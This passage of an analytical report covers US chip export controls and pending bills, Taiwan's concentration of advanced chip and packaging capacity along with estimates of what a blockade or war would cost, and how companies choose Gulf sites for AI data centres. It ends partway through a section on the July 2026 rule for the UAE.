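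Washington was meanwhile using tariffs to push SK Hynix to build in the United States. On the day the news broke, President Trump threatened duties of up to 300% on companies that do not manufacture there. *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* (Lee, 2026) reports that the US Trade Representative had proposed extra duties of up to 25% on Korean products, and had noted that Korean companies hold more than 70% of the world DRAM market. The proposal exempts chips. SK Hynix can respond to a tariff by building in America, as it is doing with its packaging plant in Indiana, but it cannot overcome a licence refusal in Dalian that way.

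Lee (2026), in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, argues that Washington is imposing heavy costs on the companies whose investment it wants. Chinese state media, which have an obvious interest in dividing Seoul from Washington, make the same argument. There are reasons for the American position, though. If a large enough pledge could buy an exception, Samsung would have reason to ask for one too, and companies could buy their way past the limit on Chinese capacity. The Commerce Department was also being asked to accept a certain and immediate increase in Chinese output in return for American output that a company could still postpone, as several have.

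### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China to fall just below the American export limits of October 2023. On 9 April 2025 the American government told Nvidia that the chip now needed a licence. Nvidia had already sold $4.6bn of H20s that quarter and could not ship another $2.5bn. It took a charge of $4.5bn, mainly for inventory and for supplies it had agreed to buy, and forecast that it would lose about $8bn of sales in the next quarter. Its shares fell about 7% the day after it disclosed the rule, though the technology-heavy Nasdaq index also fell 3%.

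The charge was large because Nvidia had designed the chips for one restricted market and could not simply send them to American customers, who wanted faster ones. The more closely a company designs a product to fit the limits of an export rule, the less the product is worth if the rule changes.

In July the government said it would grant licences after all, and in August Trump announced it would take 15% of the revenue. By then Chinese authorities were discouraging their companies from buying H20s. Nvidia recovered very little of the business, selling only about $50m of the chips in the quarter to October 2025.

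The H200 is a more powerful chip, though one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell. Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule under which it reviews licence applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. Sellers must show that American buyers have enough supply, and sales to China may not exceed half the volume sold in the United States. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips before they go to China.

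The US government also uses that test to collect a duty on the chips. The constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government could not charge Nvidia for shipping chips to China. But TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips become imports when they enter the United States for testing. The seller then pays the non-refundable 25% duty of January 2026, in addition to needing an export licence. The government earns a quarter of the price, which gives it some reason to keep granting licences, so the seller might be less likely to lose them.

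By 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reported the figures from a House committee. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon lists as having ties to the Chinese military. At an assumed $25,000 a chip, the approvals would be worth $22bn in sales and $5.5bn in duty. The requests would be worth $85bn, about as much as Nvidia's data-centre business earned worldwide in the quarter to July.

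An export licence does not guarantee sales. Nvidia described its shipments as "limited" and said that review took more than half a year. That delay is a large loss for a chip that stays competitive for only a couple of years. In November 2026 Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China despite having licences. At the time, Washington was investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company, had diverted Nvidia chips to China, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned. Beijing's own limits on foreign chips also reduced demand.

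The same month, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely in other countries' data centres. The rule also narrowed a fast track for chips that approved packaging companies handle for designers in third countries, which could hurt Samsung's contract chipmaking, South Korea's *Electronic Times* reported. Both restrictions can apply to chips and customers that never enter the United States.

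### How American rules reach foreign-made tools

The US government can claim authority over machines built abroad in several ways. A foreign product falls under US rules if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, usually 25%, though for some lithography machines any share can be enough. The foreign direct product rule also covers goods that foreign companies make with American technology or software, or in plants that depend on it. This rule reaches much of the chip industry because nearly every advanced chip is made with American machines or designed with American software. The government also forbids American citizens, residents and companies to support advanced chipmaking in China, wherever the equipment comes from.

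ASML assembles its extreme ultraviolet machines in the Netherlands with light sources from a subsidiary in San Diego, which makes it the obvious target for US export rules. But when the United States extended its controls on chipmaking tools in December 2024, it exempted shipments from the Netherlands, Japan and other countries that it expected to run similar controls themselves. The Dutch government therefore decides on most of ASML's exports. It has never allowed the company to ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China, but it still allows sales of many older types of machine there.

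The MATCH Act, a bill with support in both American parties, would press the allies to close that gap. Partner governments would have 150 days to align their controls on the sale and servicing of chipmaking tools, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). An earlier version banned servicing of restricted tools in China, but after negotiations the bill would instead require companies such as ASML to get American permission to service them.

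These machines need regular parts and maintenance, so a ban on servicing would gradually deprive Chinese fabs of equipment that a ban on new sales lets them keep using. It would extend licence exposure from ASML's future sales to machines its customers bought years ago, and to the fabs that Korean companies and TSMC run in China if the final text covered them. The Korean plants now also depend on case-by-case permission, and their owners' experience suggests that permission can be slow even when no one refuses it.

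IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9bn of ASML's sales are at risk. That would be nearly all of its sales in China, which ASML expects to provide about a fifth of its revenue in 2026. The $9bn is therefore an upper limit, and the softer servicing clause should reduce the loss. Japan's Tokyo Electron, Canon and Nikon also stand to lose sales.

The Dutch government objects to the principle of the US bill as well as its cost, and called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Unexpectedly, alignment with Washington increases ASML's licence exposure, because the Netherlands is an ally that uses American parts and depends on American goodwill. A Chinese toolmaker would ignore the same demand. But the bill's supporters fairly point out that a control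 only American toolmakers obey mostly shifts their sales to Dutch and Japanese rivals.

### The bills in Congress

By July 2026 the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included Senator Jim Banks's AI OVERWATCH Act, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Faisal describes its main terms as a ban of at least 18 months on selling Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern, and a 30-day period in which Congress could block licences for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act, which concerns tracking chips after export, accompanied it.

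Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip measures on 3 December. Faisal reported that he was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. Five days later the MATCH Act looked less certain to pass. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, considered it too broad and said it might slip to 2027. The Dutch trade minister was on his way to Washington to lobby against it. As of 8 December neither bill was law, and Congress hoped to pass the defence bill by the end of the year.

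The AI OVERWATCH Act would change who can refuse a sale. At present the executive branch alone grants licences, and it reversed its decision on the H20 within months. A statute is harder to reverse, so Nvidia could plan with more confidence, though it would be planning for no sales of the banned chips. An eighteen-month ban is short compared with the life of a fab, but it could outlast most of Blackwell's sales anywhere, because Bernstein expects shipments of the B200, a Blackwell chip, to fall almost to nothing by 2027. For chips that the ban did not cover, the 30-day period would let Congress block sales too, which would increase licence exposure.

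Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that the older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions. Nvidia loses little from the bill today because it has told investors to expect no revenue from AI chips in China.

### What the controls cost suppliers

When Washington placed Chinese companies under export controls, their American suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5% relative to the market, a total loss of some $130bn, according to a 2024 study published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The suppliers' profits, staff numbers and bank borrowing then fell. They also cut ties with Chinese customers that the controls did not cover, and there was little sign that they found replacements at home or in allied countries.

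That study and the CSIS report, which found no substantial evidence of harm to innovation, may both be right, because a share price reflects expected profits while research spending depends on the money a company has. A company that loses some Chinese customers but gains many more from AI can raise its research budget and still be worth less than if it had kept the Chinese customers. The New York study also draws mostly on years before the AI boom, when lost customers were harder to replace.

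Opponents of tighter controls say the controls weaken the side that imposes them, because lost sales reduce the money for research and give Chinese rivals a protected market. Tiahrt (2026) uses this argument in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* to oppose adding the chip bills to the defence bill. Huang made the same argument for years as head of Nvidia, and said in May 2025 that the company's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from 95% to about 50%.

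The argument that export controls would hurt Nvidia's revenue has not held up. China provided 13% of its sales in the year to January 2025 and now provides less than 3%, about $2.4bn a quarter, from less advanced chips. Total revenue still doubled, from $46.7bn in the quarter to July 2025 to $96.2bn a year later. This was not just luck. When packaging capacity limits how many AI chips the industry can make, as TSMC said in July that it did, Nvidia can use the capacity it no longer needs for China to supply other buyers. Each lost sale then costs Nvidia only the difference between what the two buyers would pay, plus any stock already made for the Chinese buyer.

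Toolmakers are less protected against losing Chinese sales. Chinese fabs mostly buy ASML's older machines, which AI chipmakers that want extreme ultraviolet machines will not buy instead. ASML has grown while China's share of its sales has fallen, but AI demand does not replace some of the lost Chinese sales. The Korean memory plants are even more exposed, because their owners cannot move them to where the demand is.

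The boom does less to weaken the second half of the opponents' argument, which concerns Chinese rivals. Samsung and SK Hynix would have had little reason to test Chinese machines without the threat to their supply of American ones, and a Chinese toolmaker that supplies their plants gains experience it can use elsewhere. But Chinese chipmakers would have wanted domestic suppliers anyway, since Beijing was promoting them well before October 2022, so nobody can say how much of those suppliers' progress the controls caused.

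The controls seem to do little financial harm because of the boom, which may not last. The harm could appear first in NAND memory. If supply exceeds demand in 2027, as TrendForce expects, Samsung and SK Hynix will be competing with YMTC for scarce orders while relying on Chinese plants that American rules do not let them upgrade.

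## Dependence on Taiwan

When a government refuses a licence or imposes a new tariff, a company loses one market or group of customers. A war over Taiwan would stop most of the world's supply of new AI chips at once, and a company's plants elsewhere would replace very little of it for several years.

### Taiwan's share of wafers and packaging

Published figures for Taiwan's share of advanced chipmaking differ mainly because they cover different chips. TSMC makes over 90% of the most advanced ones, Semafor reported in December 2025, though a little of that output now comes from Arizona. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), an American trade group, counts all capacity below 10 nanometres, including several older nodes and Samsung's fabs in South Korea. By that measure, Taiwan had 69% in 2022 and South Korea 31%, according to TrendForce.

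Most forecasters expect Taiwan's share of advanced chip capacity to fall. SIA's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024) forecasts that the American share will rise from zero in 2022 to 28% in 2032, while Taiwan's will fall to 47%. In March 2025, TrendForce estimated that the American share would be 22% in 2030, according to I-Connect007's *U.S. to Hold Over 20% of Advanced Semiconductor Capacity by 2030*. By December it had raised that estimate to 28%, according to SemiMedia's *Global chip capacity shifts as U.S. advanced node share seen reaching 28%* (2025). These forecasts rely on companies' planned opening dates, some of which have since moved earlier and others later.

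Packaging is more concentrated in Taiwan than wafer production is. All of TSMC's packaging sites are there, and capacity for its main packaging method rose from about 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, according to estimates that Epoch AI collected. TSMC was still sending all of its chips to Taiwan for packaging in 2026, according to AllMind AI's *AI's next bottleneck*, so processors made at its Arizona fab had to be shipped there before they could be used.

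TSMC makes about 90% of AI server processors, and the world would lose at least that share if Taiwan stopped production today. Chinese fabs make much of the rest for Chinese customers, so the United States would lose a larger share of its supply than China would.

### Earthquake, blockade and invasion

An earthquake is the mildest of the three. Taiwan's strongest in 25 years struck on 3 April 2024. TSMC had more than 70% of its machines running again within ten hours, and later put the loss at about NT$3bn, or less than $100m. Its fabs are spread across several science parks along the west coast, so even a worse earthquake would probably spare some of them. But packaging for AI chips could stop for months if a key packaging site were damaged.

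A blockade could stop the fabs without damaging them. Taiwan imports more than 95% of its energy. In 2025 its stocks of liquefied natural gas, which fuels over 40% of its electricity, would have lasted about 11 days. The government could keep the fabs running longer by rationing power, but they also need a steady supply of imported gases and chemicals. Finished chips leave by air, so shipments might continue for a while after tankers stopped arriving. TSMC held 87 days of inventory in mid-2026, but much of a chipmaker's inventory is unfinished wafers, which customers can't use if the fab stops.

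An invasion of Taiwan could permanently end chip production there. Fabs need clean air, stable power and thousands of experienced staff, and fighting would threaten all of these even if no missile hit a fab. New plants elsewhere would take years to build, and equipment makers could not supply them all at once.

The best-known estimate of the cost of a conflict over Taiwan comes from Bloomberg Economics, which in January 2024 modelled a war and a blockade. In the war scenario, the United States joins the fighting, Taiwan's chip production stops, trade between China and the rich democracies collapses and financial markets fall. Bloomberg puts the cost at about $10tn in the first year.

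| Loss of output in the first year | War | Blockade without war |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 40% | 12% |
| China | 17% | 9% |
| United States | 7% | 3% |
| World | 10% | 5% |

In December 2022 Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated that a blockade alone would put more than $2tn of yearly economic activity at risk, before counting sanctions or any military response. As much as $1.6tn of that was revenue of companies that need Taiwanese chips. Bloomberg's 5% estimate for a blockade is about $5tn, more than twice Rhodium's figure. The two figures measure slightly different things, since Rhodium counted activity at risk and left out sanctions. Both depend on guesses about how quickly companies could find substitutes, and both predate the surge in AI spending. Hyperscalers now spend heavily on equipment that would be unobtainable during a blockade, so the American loss would probably be larger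 now than in either estimate.

### What an Arizona fab still needs from Taiwan

TSMC develops each new process at a "mother fab" in Taiwan. Engineers there work out the thousands of steps, raise the share of working chips to a profitable level and then transfer the process to plants abroad. Taiwan's science minister, Wu Cheng-wen, told parliament in December 2026 that the mother fabs for all advanced processes would stay on the island. Without them, TSMC's Arizona plants could keep making chips with their existing processes but would have great trouble moving to a new one.

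It would also run short of people. Most of TSMC's research staff work in Taiwan, and the company flew in Taiwanese workers to install the machines in its first Arizona fab. Taiwan itself has too few engineers. Wu said about 5,000 people a year finish master's degrees or doctorates in chip-related fields, which he called insufficient. The number of science and engineering graduates fell by 32% between the 2004 and 2023 school years.

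TSMC makes most of its masks in Taiwan. A mask is a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of a chip, and a leading-edge design needs dozens of them. An American fab cut off from Taiwan could keep printing from the masks it held until they wore out, but a customer with a new design would have to find another mask maker that could meet TSMC's specifications.

Memory production also depends partly on Taiwan. SK Hynix, the largest supplier of high-bandwidth memory, has TSMC make the bottom layer of its newest stacks. A war in Taiwan would therefore stop production of some of the best Korean memory, even though the Korean plants would survive.

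Taiwan also has hundreds of smaller suppliers. Cliff Hou, a TSMC executive who heads Taiwan's chip industry association, said in November that other countries struggle to match the island because it has the whole supply chain in one place and a habit of working as a team, SETN reported. He has an interest in saying so, but TSMC's experience in Arizona supports his point about suppliers, because the company has had to bring many of them with it.

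### How much AI chip supply would survive

TSMC's plans for Arizona allow a rough estimate for later years. The calculation leaves out Samsung, Intel and Chinese chipmakers, and it makes these assumptions:

- **Total wafers.** N2, N3 and N5 provided 66% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026. If wafers bring in 85% of its $40.2bn of sales and sell for $20,000 each, it makes about 375,000 a month at these nodes. Suppose that this grows to 500,000 by late 2028 and 700,000 by 2032.
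- **Wafers made abroad.** TSMC said in 2022 that its first two Arizona fabs would make over 600,000 wafers a year, or about 25,000 a month each. Suppose that both are full in late 2028, and that five fabs of this size are full in 2032. A Japanese fab will add 6,000 N3 wafers a month from December 2028, according to Newtalk's *台積電在熊本建3奈米廠 日本批准補助資格* (2026), and perhaps 15,000 by 2032.
- **AI's share.** AI chips use 30% of all these wafers.
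- **Packaging.** If capacity keeps growing at the 80% a year that TSMC expects, it will reach about 230,000 wafers a month at the end of 2027. Suppose that the industry has 250,000 in late 2028 and 400,000 in 2032, of which 10,000 and then 60,000 are outside Taiwan.

| | Late 2028 | 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers made outside Taiwan | 10% | 20% |
| Part of AI's wafer needs they could meet if AI chips got them all | 33% | 67% |
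| Packaging outside Taiwan | 4% | 15% |
| AI chip supply that survives | 4% | 15% |

Packaging capacity limits the supply of finished AI chips in both years. In 2028, that supply would not rise if governments redirected every surviving wafer from phone and computer makers to AI companies, or if Arizona had another fab. Adding packaging capacity for 10,000 wafers a month outside Taiwan would double the surviving supply, from 4% to 8%. A packaging plant also costs less than a fab, so building one is the cheaper way to reduce the damage until wafers become the limit again.

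The packaging figures are the weakest part of the estimate. TSMC has given no firm date for either of its Arizona packaging plants, and Amkor's nearby plant should open only in 2028. If all three were late, survival in 2028 could be close to zero. It could also be higher than 4%, because Intel, which already packages chips for Amazon, and some Korean plants can do similar work, and engineers would find ways to use simpler methods in an emergency. But customers would need time to redesign their products for a different method.

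Four percent of the 2026 volume of AI equipment is about 1.4 gigawatts a year, less than a tenth of what the United States alone is adding. Existing data centres would keep running, but their owners could not replace ageing chips.

### The silicon shield

Many people in Taiwan hope that this dependence protects the island. The journalist Craig Addison proposed the idea in 2000 and called it the silicon shield. In November 2026 Campbell (2026), in *How Taiwan Is Turning Tech Supremacy Into a Security Shield*, reported that Taiwan was betting on its technology, from chips to drones, to deter Beijing. The argument has four premises:

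1. A war would stop Taiwan's fabs.
2. Losing them would badly hurt both China and the United States.
3. Leaders in both countries know this, so Beijing is less willing to attack and Washington more willing to defend the island.
4. Each plant that opens abroad makes the loss smaller, and therefore weakens deterrence.

TSMC's fabs need Dutch lithography machines, Japanese chemicals and American software, and those countries would cut off a plant that China captured. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) accepts that China would be tempted to seize the fabs if TSMC could make chips from Taiwanese inputs alone, because it could then reach the leading edge in one step. Because TSMC can't, Pham and Scholten think the network behind it does more to deter an attack than TSMC itself. They prefer to call this network a "silicon testudo", after the Roman formation in which soldiers overlapped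 their shields.

Beijing could also pressure Taiwan without going to war, for example by having its coastguard inspect ships bound for the island while letting fuel and cargo planes through. The fabs would keep working and few chips would be lost, but Taiwan would have conceded that China controls its ports. The silicon shield offers little protection against this because it relies on the threat of a catastrophic chip shortage, which a quarantine need not cause. The risk of escalation might still deter Beijing, but it could judge that risk worth taking.

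The second premise is plainly true of the United States but less clearly true of China, which American export controls have already cut off from TSMC's best chips. Each tightening of the controls has probably weakened the shield a little, because it leaves China with less to lose if the fabs are destroyed. Some Chinese planners might welcome their destruction, since it would set back American AI more than Chinese AI. However, China still buys many older Taiwanese chips for the electronics it exports, and in Bloomberg's model it loses more than twice as large a share of its output as the United States. Much of that loss comes from the collapse of China's trade, which a war would cause even if the fabs were elsewhere.

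The usual objection to the third premise is that Russia invaded Ukraine despite depending heavily on energy sales to Europe. Pham and Scholten answer that the country could redirect its oil, and that an army could seize the land and resources Russia wanted but could not seize a chip supply chain. They also cite the political scientist Dale Copeland, who argued that trade keeps the peace only while leaders expect it to continue. If China's leaders expect to lose access to foreign chips and machines permanently, they have less to lose from war. The premise also assumes that a leader would weigh economic costs heavily in a decision about sovereignty, and nobody outside Beijing knows whether Xi Jinping would.

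Awareness of the danger may make Washington readier to defend Taiwan, as the argument requires. In *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, Goldstein (2026) sees that readiness as a risk to Americans, because dependence on the chips could pull them into a war. Awareness of the danger also gives Washington a reason to move the fabs, which it has been doing.

The fourth premise, which bears on investment, is correct in principle, but the amounts matter. If only 4% of AI chip supply would survive in 2028, the Arizona plants will have done little to reduce the loss. They could reduce it noticeably by 2032, when 15% might survive, but a country that lost 85% of its new AI chips would still have a very strong reason to prevent the war. American support for Taiwan is also older than the island's chip industry. Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act in 1979, and President Clinton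 sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area in 1996, when TSMC was a small company well behind the leading edge.

People who worry that plants abroad weaken Taiwan's "silicon shield" could argue that an American decision to fight would be close, so a modest change in the stakes might tip it, and that Beijing and Washington will be looking at the trend. But the investments may also win support for Taiwan, since its January trade deal rewards it for building in America. On balance, the plants abroad will probably have little effect on deterrence before the early 2030s. After that, the effect will depend more on where companies package chips than on where they make wafers.

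### The N-2 rule and the fabs at home

Taiwan's government restricts which nodes TSMC may take abroad, but it has not restricted packaging in the same way. In 2025 parliament revised the Industrial Innovation Act, and the new Article 22 lets officials attach conditions to overseas investments. heise's *Now official* reports that Premier Cho Jung-tai said the revision was essentially about TSMC and would support an "N minus 1" rule, under which a foreign fab must be at least one generation behind the newest in Taiwan.

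Officials then proposed N-2, a gap of two generations. The deputy science minister, Lin Fa-cheng, said in Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan considers TSMC export ban* that once TSMC had a 1.2- or 1.4-nanometre process at home, it could make only 1.6-nanometre chips abroad. His example left unclear how generations would be counted, because 1.6 is two generations behind 1.2 but only one behind 1.4.

A year later, on 8 December 2026, Wu told parliament that the government followed the N-2 rule but had still "not codified" it, according to 蕃新聞's *N-2原則未明文化 吳誠文：明年下半年進1.4奈米* (2026). He relied on consensus with the industry and on the government's seat on TSMC's board. Cho called the rule a tacit understanding. Liu Shu-pin, an opposition legislator, objected that a rule without a legal basis or penalties would not stop a company from leaving in a crisis.

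Whether TSMC will comply in 2027 depends on whether trial production counts. Wu's rule of thumb is that the number in a node's name shrinks by a factor of 0.7 with each generation, which gives 3, 2 and 1.4 nanometres. TSMC's second Arizona fab should start making N3 chips in the third quarter of 2027. Wu said that Taiwan would start 1.4-nanometre production in the second half of that year, so N3 would then be two generations old. But TSMC plans only trial production of A14, its 1.4-nanometre node, in 2027, with volume production in 2028. For some months Arizona would be just one generation behind what Taiwan makes in volume.

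TSMC could avoid the problem by counting A16, a version of N2 that delivers power through the back of the chip, as a separate generation. It would also have to count A16 this way for its third Arizona fab, which should make N2 chips from around the middle of 2028. N2 is two generations behind A14 if A16 counts and one if it does not. The rule may therefore slow TSMC by months, but it is loose enough to fit the company's existing schedule.

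Taiwan has more control over the money, because TSMC needs the economics ministry's approval for large investments abroad. The ministry has approved $44bn for the United States since December 2020, according to Focus Taiwan's *Economics Ministry approves US$44B in TSMC U.S. investments since 2020* (2026). That is a sixth of the $265bn TSMC has pledged. TSMC will need many more approvals unless its American subsidiary raises the rest through its own profits, loans and tax credits, and Taipei can ask for something in return for each one. A refusal would anger Washington, so this power is probably more useful for setting conditions than for stopping a fab.

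TSMC's building programme at home does more than the N-2 rule to keep the industry in Taiwan. The company has 13 new plants there, compared with five under construction in Arizona. It is also converting N5 machines in Taiwan to make N3 chips, which adds capacity without a new building. Arizona has no comparable stock of N5 machines to convert. Shortages of engineers and clean electricity in Taiwan could still push TSMC abroad, even if politics did not, and Taiwan's share in 2036 could then fall short of the 80% forecast by the economics ministry.

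### What the risk is worth

Public estimates of the chance of war are few and vague. In 2021 Philip Davidson, then commander of US forces in the Indo-Pacific, told senators that China might move against Taiwan within six years. In 2023 the CIA's director, William Burns, said Xi Jinping had told his armed forces to be ready to invade by 2027, but that this did not mean he had decided to attack. In a survey of American and Taiwanese specialists published by the think tank CSIS in January 2024, most thought China could impose a quarantine or blockade, but far fewer thought it could invade successfully. A company cannot get a probability of war from these sources, but it can calculate how high the probability would have to be to justify its spending.

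TSMC's overseas fabs should eventually cost it $5bn to $7bn a year in lost margin. If the loss of Taiwan lasted five years and a fifth of TSMC's output survived, the surviving fabs would earn a gross profit of about $23bn a year at normal prices, or $116bn in all. As insurance, they would pay for themselves only if the chance of losing Taiwan were at least about 5% a year. If a shortage tripled the price of chips, the break-even chance would fall to about 1.3%. TSMC might not want to charge that much, since C.C. Wei told investors in July that the company does not suddenly multiply its prices. These sums suggest that fear of war alone would not have led TSMC to build in Arizona, and that tariffs, subsidies and customers' wishes must have been much of the reason.

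Shareholders can do a similar calculation. If a company's earnings grow steadily, its shares are worth roughly E / (r − g + p), where E is yearly earnings, r the return investors require, g the growth rate and p the yearly chance of losing everything. With r − g at 4%, the shares are worth 25 times earnings when p is zero, 20 times at a 1% chance and less than 17 times at 2%. A small change in investors' view of the risk to Taiwan should therefore move the price a lot. Warren Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway, bought more than $4bn of TSMC shares in 2022 and sold them within months. Buffett praised the business but disliked its location. Most investors have kept their shares, either because they think the chance is well below 1% or because they expect a war to ruin their other shares too.

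Ordinary property policies exclude war, and no insurer could pay for the loss of an industry as large as Taiwan's chip making. Shareholders, customers and, in practice, governments therefore bear the risk.

Customers have hedged only a little. Besides its contract with Samsung, Tesla has planned the $55bn Terafab with SpaceX, according to TechInsights' *Chip Observer*. Intel and Samsung have also become more credible alternatives to TSMC. Both brought 2-nanometre-class products to market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC's first, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But these were their own laptop and phone processors, which don't show that either company can make a rival's large AI chip in volume. Samsung's main fabs are also in South Korea, which a wider war could reach.

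TSMC's share of the contract chipmaking market grew to 72% in the first quarter of 2026, according to TelecomLead's *Global Foundry Market Hits Record $47.95 bn in Q1 2026* (2026). Much of the reason is that changing supplier is slow. Wei told analysts that a customer has to learn the new process, test its designs and wait for capacity, which takes about five years. Competition also discourages switching. A chip designer that moved to a weaker process to guard against war would lose sales to its rivals every year until war came. If it stayed with TSMC and war did come, its rivals would be no better off. Each company can therefore act sensibly while the industry takes far more risk than its members would choose together.

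The shortage also pushes customers toward Taiwan. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reported that leaders of AI companies consistently name chipmaking capacity as the limit on their growth. Some buyers prepay to reserve that capacity, and AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI processors, announced more than $10bn of investment in Taiwan's chip industry, according to the same TechInsights review. Such spending protects a company from running out of chips next year, but it also puts more of its money and future supply where a war would stop production. Customers currently spend far more on chips than on guarding against that disruption.

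## Choosing foreign countries for data centres

Chips made in Taiwan go to data centres all over the world, and the companies that buy them have far more choice of site than TSMC has for its plants. Most still choose America. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, put the American share of the world's AI computing power at almost three quarters in May 2025. But building in America is getting harder. *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, from the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington, cites a 2026 Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, and an International Energy Agency estimate that weak grids could delay about a fifth of planned data centres.

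### What a company looks for in a host

Companies usually consider power first, because a site is useless until someone can supply it with hundreds of megawatts. The Gulf states have plenty of land and can build gas and solar plants beside a campus. Their state funds will also pay for buildings that an American company would otherwise have to finance.

Network delay matters less for AI than for most online services. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a signal takes at least 32 milliseconds to reach a data centre 3,200 km away and return. That is too slow for some financial trading but hardly noticeable with a chatbot that takes seconds to answer. Companies that train models can accept far longer delays because no user is waiting.

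The host country's law determines who can demand access to data and how quickly a company can get a permit. In April 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft law that would let foreign governments apply their own laws to data held in designated Saudi centres.

None of this helps if the US government blocks the export of chips to the site. Suppose the buildings and power equipment for a one-gigawatt site cost $12bn. Multiplying by Epoch AI's annual cost factor of 0.13 for buildings gives nearly $1.6bn a year, whether or not the site contains any computers. If electricity is 3 cents per kilowatt-hour cheaper than at home, the company saves about $260m a year. A one-year wait for an export licence would cancel about six years of those savings, before counting lost sales.

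If a host country's alignment with Washington cuts the chance of that one-year wait from 20% to 5%, it is worth about $230m per gigawatt, nearly as much as a year of cheap power. The company faces the risk again each time it replaces its chips. A trusted host can charge more for its land and power, or win tenants that would otherwise go elsewhere.

### The Gulf states choose a side

In late 2023 the Biden administration effectively barred Nvidia's best chips from Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, fearing that they would reach China. According to *Trump’s AI thaw*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, flagship projects then stalled, and Chinese companies offered Gulf states AI platforms with few limits on their use.

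The UAE's main AI company, G42, had filled its data centres with Chinese equipment, which it agreed to remove. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5bn in G42 and took a seat on its board, and G42 moved its services to Microsoft's cloud. A month later the two companies announced a $1bn project in Kenya. The Washington Institute's *Semiconductors, AI, and the Gulf* cites the project as an example of both the promise and the danger of such partnerships.

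G42 gave up its Chinese equipment to align itself with the United States, without any guarantee of American chips. The decision was irreversible, and for a while it looked like a poor one. The AI diffusion rule of 13 January 2025 exempted 18 close allies, including Finland, Japan and Taiwan, but capped chip exports to most other countries, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India and Malaysia.

The ordinary cap was about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, per country through 2027. A government that signed a security agreement with Washington could double it. Approved American cloud companies could install more, but they had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7% in any one capped country. The rule would have treated most countries roughly the same regardless of their alignment, because removing Chinese equipment would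 not have moved a country into the exempt group.

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before the president arrived in Abu Dhabi. Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy called the change a gamble that American companies would earn enough by competing with Chinese suppliers in the Gulf to outweigh the risk of leaks.

### The campus in Abu Dhabi

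During the visit the two governments announced a planned 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which would be the largest outside the United States. The White House said the UAE would also invest in American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. Reuters reported that a draft deal would allow the UAE to import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies. G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and Cisco then announced Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster on the campus, with the first 200 MW due in 2026.

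Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026) reports that the finished campus could hold 2.5 million processors. That allows 2 kilowatts for each processor, and importing them all would take five years under the reported draft. At Bernstein's October price of $39.5bn a gigawatt, the 5-gigawatt campus would cost nearly $200bn.

The US Commerce Department announced the first approvals on 19 November 2025 in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. It authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, with security and reporting conditions. At 2 kilowatts each, 35,000 chips need about 70 MW, or 7% of Stargate UAE's capacity. Earlier that day, Humain had said it planned to buy 600,000 chips.

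The approvals were still generous compared with the withdrawn Biden rule. A GB300 counts as at least two and a half H100s, so each company could buy more computing power than the rule's ordinary cap for its whole country. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* had predicted that G42 would receive vastly more than the rule allowed.

American operators in Abu Dhabi could get chips sooner than Emirati ones, even after export restrictions eased. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had already brought the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips into the UAE under Biden-era licences. In September it had received permission for another 60,400.

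### The July 2026 rule

On 26 March 2026, during the war with Iran, American and Emirati officials met to discuss export controls. Washington promised continued access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The main change came on 10 July, when the Commerce Department freed selected buyers in the UAE from licences altogether. Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) gives the terms:

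| Buyer in the UAE | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
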